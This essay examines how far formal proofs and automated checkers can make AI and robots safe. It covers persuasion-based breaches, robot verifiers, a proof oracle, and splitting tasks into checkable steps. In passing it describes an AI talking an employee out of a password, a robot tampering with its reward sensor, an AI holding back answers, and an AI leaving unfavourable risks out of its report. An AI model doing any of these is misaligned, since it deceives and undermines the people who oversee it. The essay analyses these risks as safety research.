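The usual objection is that a proof about an action covers only a model of the world. Tegmark and Omohundro, for example, consider it quite easy to state formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Suppose engineers prove this for a company's server, and an AI then talks an employee into giving away a password. An intruder who uses that password has valid credentials, so the theorem remains true even though the server has been breached. The formal model included passwords but left out the people who know them, and a persuasive AI would target those people.

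The difficulty is greater for the DNA machine, because proving that a sequence is safe for humans requires a formal model of what the molecule does in a human body and how it might change as it spreads. Paulson answered a similar objection from Fetzer by saying that engineers also test what they have proved. That answer works less well here, because Tegmark and Omohundro want a guarantee against a hostile AI more capable than people. Such an AI would search for places where the model is wrong, and some failures would leave no chance to test again.

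They would presumably reply that the models can be good enough, since they believe formal systems can precisely describe physical, digital and even social behaviour. That belief is reasonable for a chip but hard to accept for a society.

Engineers could instead prove a more modest claim, that the DNA machine makes only sequences on an approved list. This avoids much of the difficulty because the proof needs a model of the machine but not of the body. The people who approve the list must still answer the hard question of which sequences are safe. They can be wrong, and an AI that advises them can mislead them, but at least everyone knows who makes that judgement.

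### What a robot's checker can measure

Roboticists face the gap between model and world every day. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, survey roughly 150 verifiers for robots, from human reviewers to formal proofs. They explain why physical tasks lack the cheap, well-defined criteria of mathematics and code:

- a robot's sensors give an imperfect picture of whether it has succeeded;
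- trials on real robots take physical time;
- the verdict often has to come before the task ends, because a single wrong movement can break something;
- success comes in degrees, so a plain pass or failure loses information.

One common method scores a movement against a formal rule. Take their example of a rule that a gripper must close within 0.25 metres of a table. If it closes at a distance *d*, the score, called the satisfaction margin, is

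0.25 − *d*.

Closing at 0.05 metres gives a margin of +0.20, which is comfortably safe, and closing at 0.30 metres gives −0.05, which is a violation. The arithmetic is as mechanical as checking a proof in Lean, but the distance *d* comes from a sensor. If a camera reads 0.30 metres as 0.24, the margin comes out at +0.01 and the check misses the violation.

A simulator avoids this because it stores the exact position of every object, so a program can check whether the cup is on the shelf. But the simulator may not behave like the real kitchen. Wan and colleagues describe the same problem with videos that AI models generate to predict what a robot would do. Such a video can overstate the robot's ability by showing it succeed where the real one would have failed.

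The strongest guarantees from formal methods are certificates that prove a robot will stay within safe limits on every possible path. Wan and colleagues add that these guarantees hold only when the criteria, the estimated state and the assumptions about motion accurately represent the task. This repeats the objection to provably safe actions, this time from a field that uses such proofs.

The survey compares verifiers on two scales. Availability is how cheap, early and frequent their verdicts are, and credibility is how much a high score reveals about success at the intended task. Across the verifiers it covers, credibility falls as availability rises. People's verdicts come closest to the intended task but are expensive, so researchers use them to train cheaper models that imitate human judgement, which reintroduces a learned judge and the flaws it acquires in training.

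A rule-based robot verifier still can't be persuaded, but it judges a measurement of an event, and that measurement can be manipulated. A robot in training could learn to tamper with the reward function's input by holding its gripper where the camera's distance reading is wrong. This is little risk for a proof checker, because the proof file it reads is the thing it has to judge.

### The charge that a proof oracle is useless

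In Yudkowsky's dialogue about the provability oracle, which reports only whether a sealed-off AI has proved a chosen theorem, Bob accepts that the design may be safe but calls it useless. Alice suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis. When Bob asks how the answer would save the world, she replies that the oracle could advance mathematics by centuries. He grants that some fields might end up decades ahead, but estimates that his own, the theory of safe AI, would gain perhaps a week or a month. Researchers in that field rarely know which theorem they want, and most of their work is thinking up theorems rather than proving them.

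Machine-checked theorems can have practical value, as events in late 2026 showed. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers by one of its models on lattice cryptography, the basis of new standards meant to resist quantum computers. One gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems much faster than expected, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The proofs are machine-checked. The Cryptography Incident Review Group found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the US standards, but expected it to improve. Within days, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptographic research, which suggests that the agency thought the results had practical consequences.

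Even an oracle that outputs a single bit can be useful in cryptography. If someone submitted the statement "a fast quantum algorithm for this lattice problem exists" and the oracle returned a 1, the people who maintain cryptographic standards would learn that they could no longer rely on the problem being hard. An attacker would learn the same thing but would still have to find the algorithm.

Bob could answer that people had to write the statement first. A good test of this is the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. Researchers had shown that it was at most about 2.37, and many expected it to be 2. In November, as Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (2026), OpenAI released a proof that it is 9/4. Hardly anyone would have thought to submit that figure to an oracle.

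They could have found it by asking, though. They submit "the exponent is at most 2.185", the middle of the range from 2 to 2.37, together with its negation. Whichever one the oracle proves cuts the range in half. After nine rounds the range is

0.37 / 2^9 ≈ 0.0007

wide, and somebody would notice that 9/4 lies inside it and submit that. This assumes that the AI can prove every step and doesn't hold back.

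The method works because people already knew what they were looking for, a number within a known range. People had also chosen the questions behind the year's other famous proofs, some of them many decades earlier. Bob's complaint still holds where definitions are missing. A researcher who wants an AI to keep its goals as it improves itself has to define "keep its goals" mathematically, and no sequence of yes-or-no questions about theorems will supply that definition. A good definition is valuable for what people can do with it later. Finding one therefore fails two of the conditions, because the criterion for success concerns effects and nobody can write it beforehand.

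Choosing research questions may not remain a human task for long. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes AI at the company carrying out well-defined tasks while people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. METR's results on evaluation design suggest that models are close to being useful for that kind of judgement. If they become useful for it, AI will propose theorems as well as prove them, and will gain the influence over people that comes with choosing the questions.

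Bob was therefore wrong about the value of proofs, but he was right about the limits of checking them. He also set a very high standard by asking whether the oracle could save the world, since nearly every useful tool would fail that test.

### Splitting a large task into checkable pieces

A task that no program can judge as a whole may consist of parts that programs can judge. In the benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, for example, each of the 69 tasks is a chain of 5 to 15 steps, and each of the 574 steps has its own verifier. In one task, an agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua 5.1, then upgrades it version by version to Lua 5.5, building on its own earlier code each time.

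Models often passed individual steps but rarely whole tasks. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 18.5% of its attempts, and no model completed 38 of the tasks. Simple arithmetic accounts for much of this. An agent that passes each of eight steps with probability 0.8, independently, completes the chain with probability

0.8^8 ≈ 0.17.

Splitting doesn't make the whole any easier, then, but it shows where the work went wrong and gives training a reward before the end.

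Most of the verifiers also retest earlier behaviour, because a new step can break an old one. Sometimes, though, an old result should change. Lua 5.3 introduced a separate integer type, so some calculations that were correct in the previous version must now give different results. Somebody has to specify which old results are still correct, and in this case Lua's designers had already done so.

Zeng and colleagues split their tasks into steps using existing specifications, release histories and reference programs. Software engineers with at least five years' experience then judged the split, reviewing every task twice and asking, among other things, whether each step was a real unit of progress. New software has no release history to follow, so its developers have to invent the steps and decide for themselves whether they add up to the program they want.

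In mathematics, a proof checker can also judge how a problem is split into parts. If an AI divides a theorem *T* into lemmas *A* and *B*, it also has to prove that *A* and *B* together imply *T*. If they don't, the proof fails the check, so nobody needs to trust whoever proposed the split. The same holds for programs with full formal specifications, but not for programs judged by tests alone, because features that pass separately can fail together.

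Splitting a task into parts that a program can check helps least when the whole task is hardest to judge. Suppose a company asks an AI whether to expand into Brazil, and the AI divides the question into a market forecast, a budget and a hiring plan. A program can confirm that the budget adds up and that the hiring plan stays within it. But judging whether these three parts settle the question is almost as hard as answering it. The AI may have left out the legal risks because it had nothing good to report about them, and the directors could miss the omission because the checks passed. They would do better to write their own list of parts before the AI starts, and to treat any additions or cuts it suggests as advice from an interested party.
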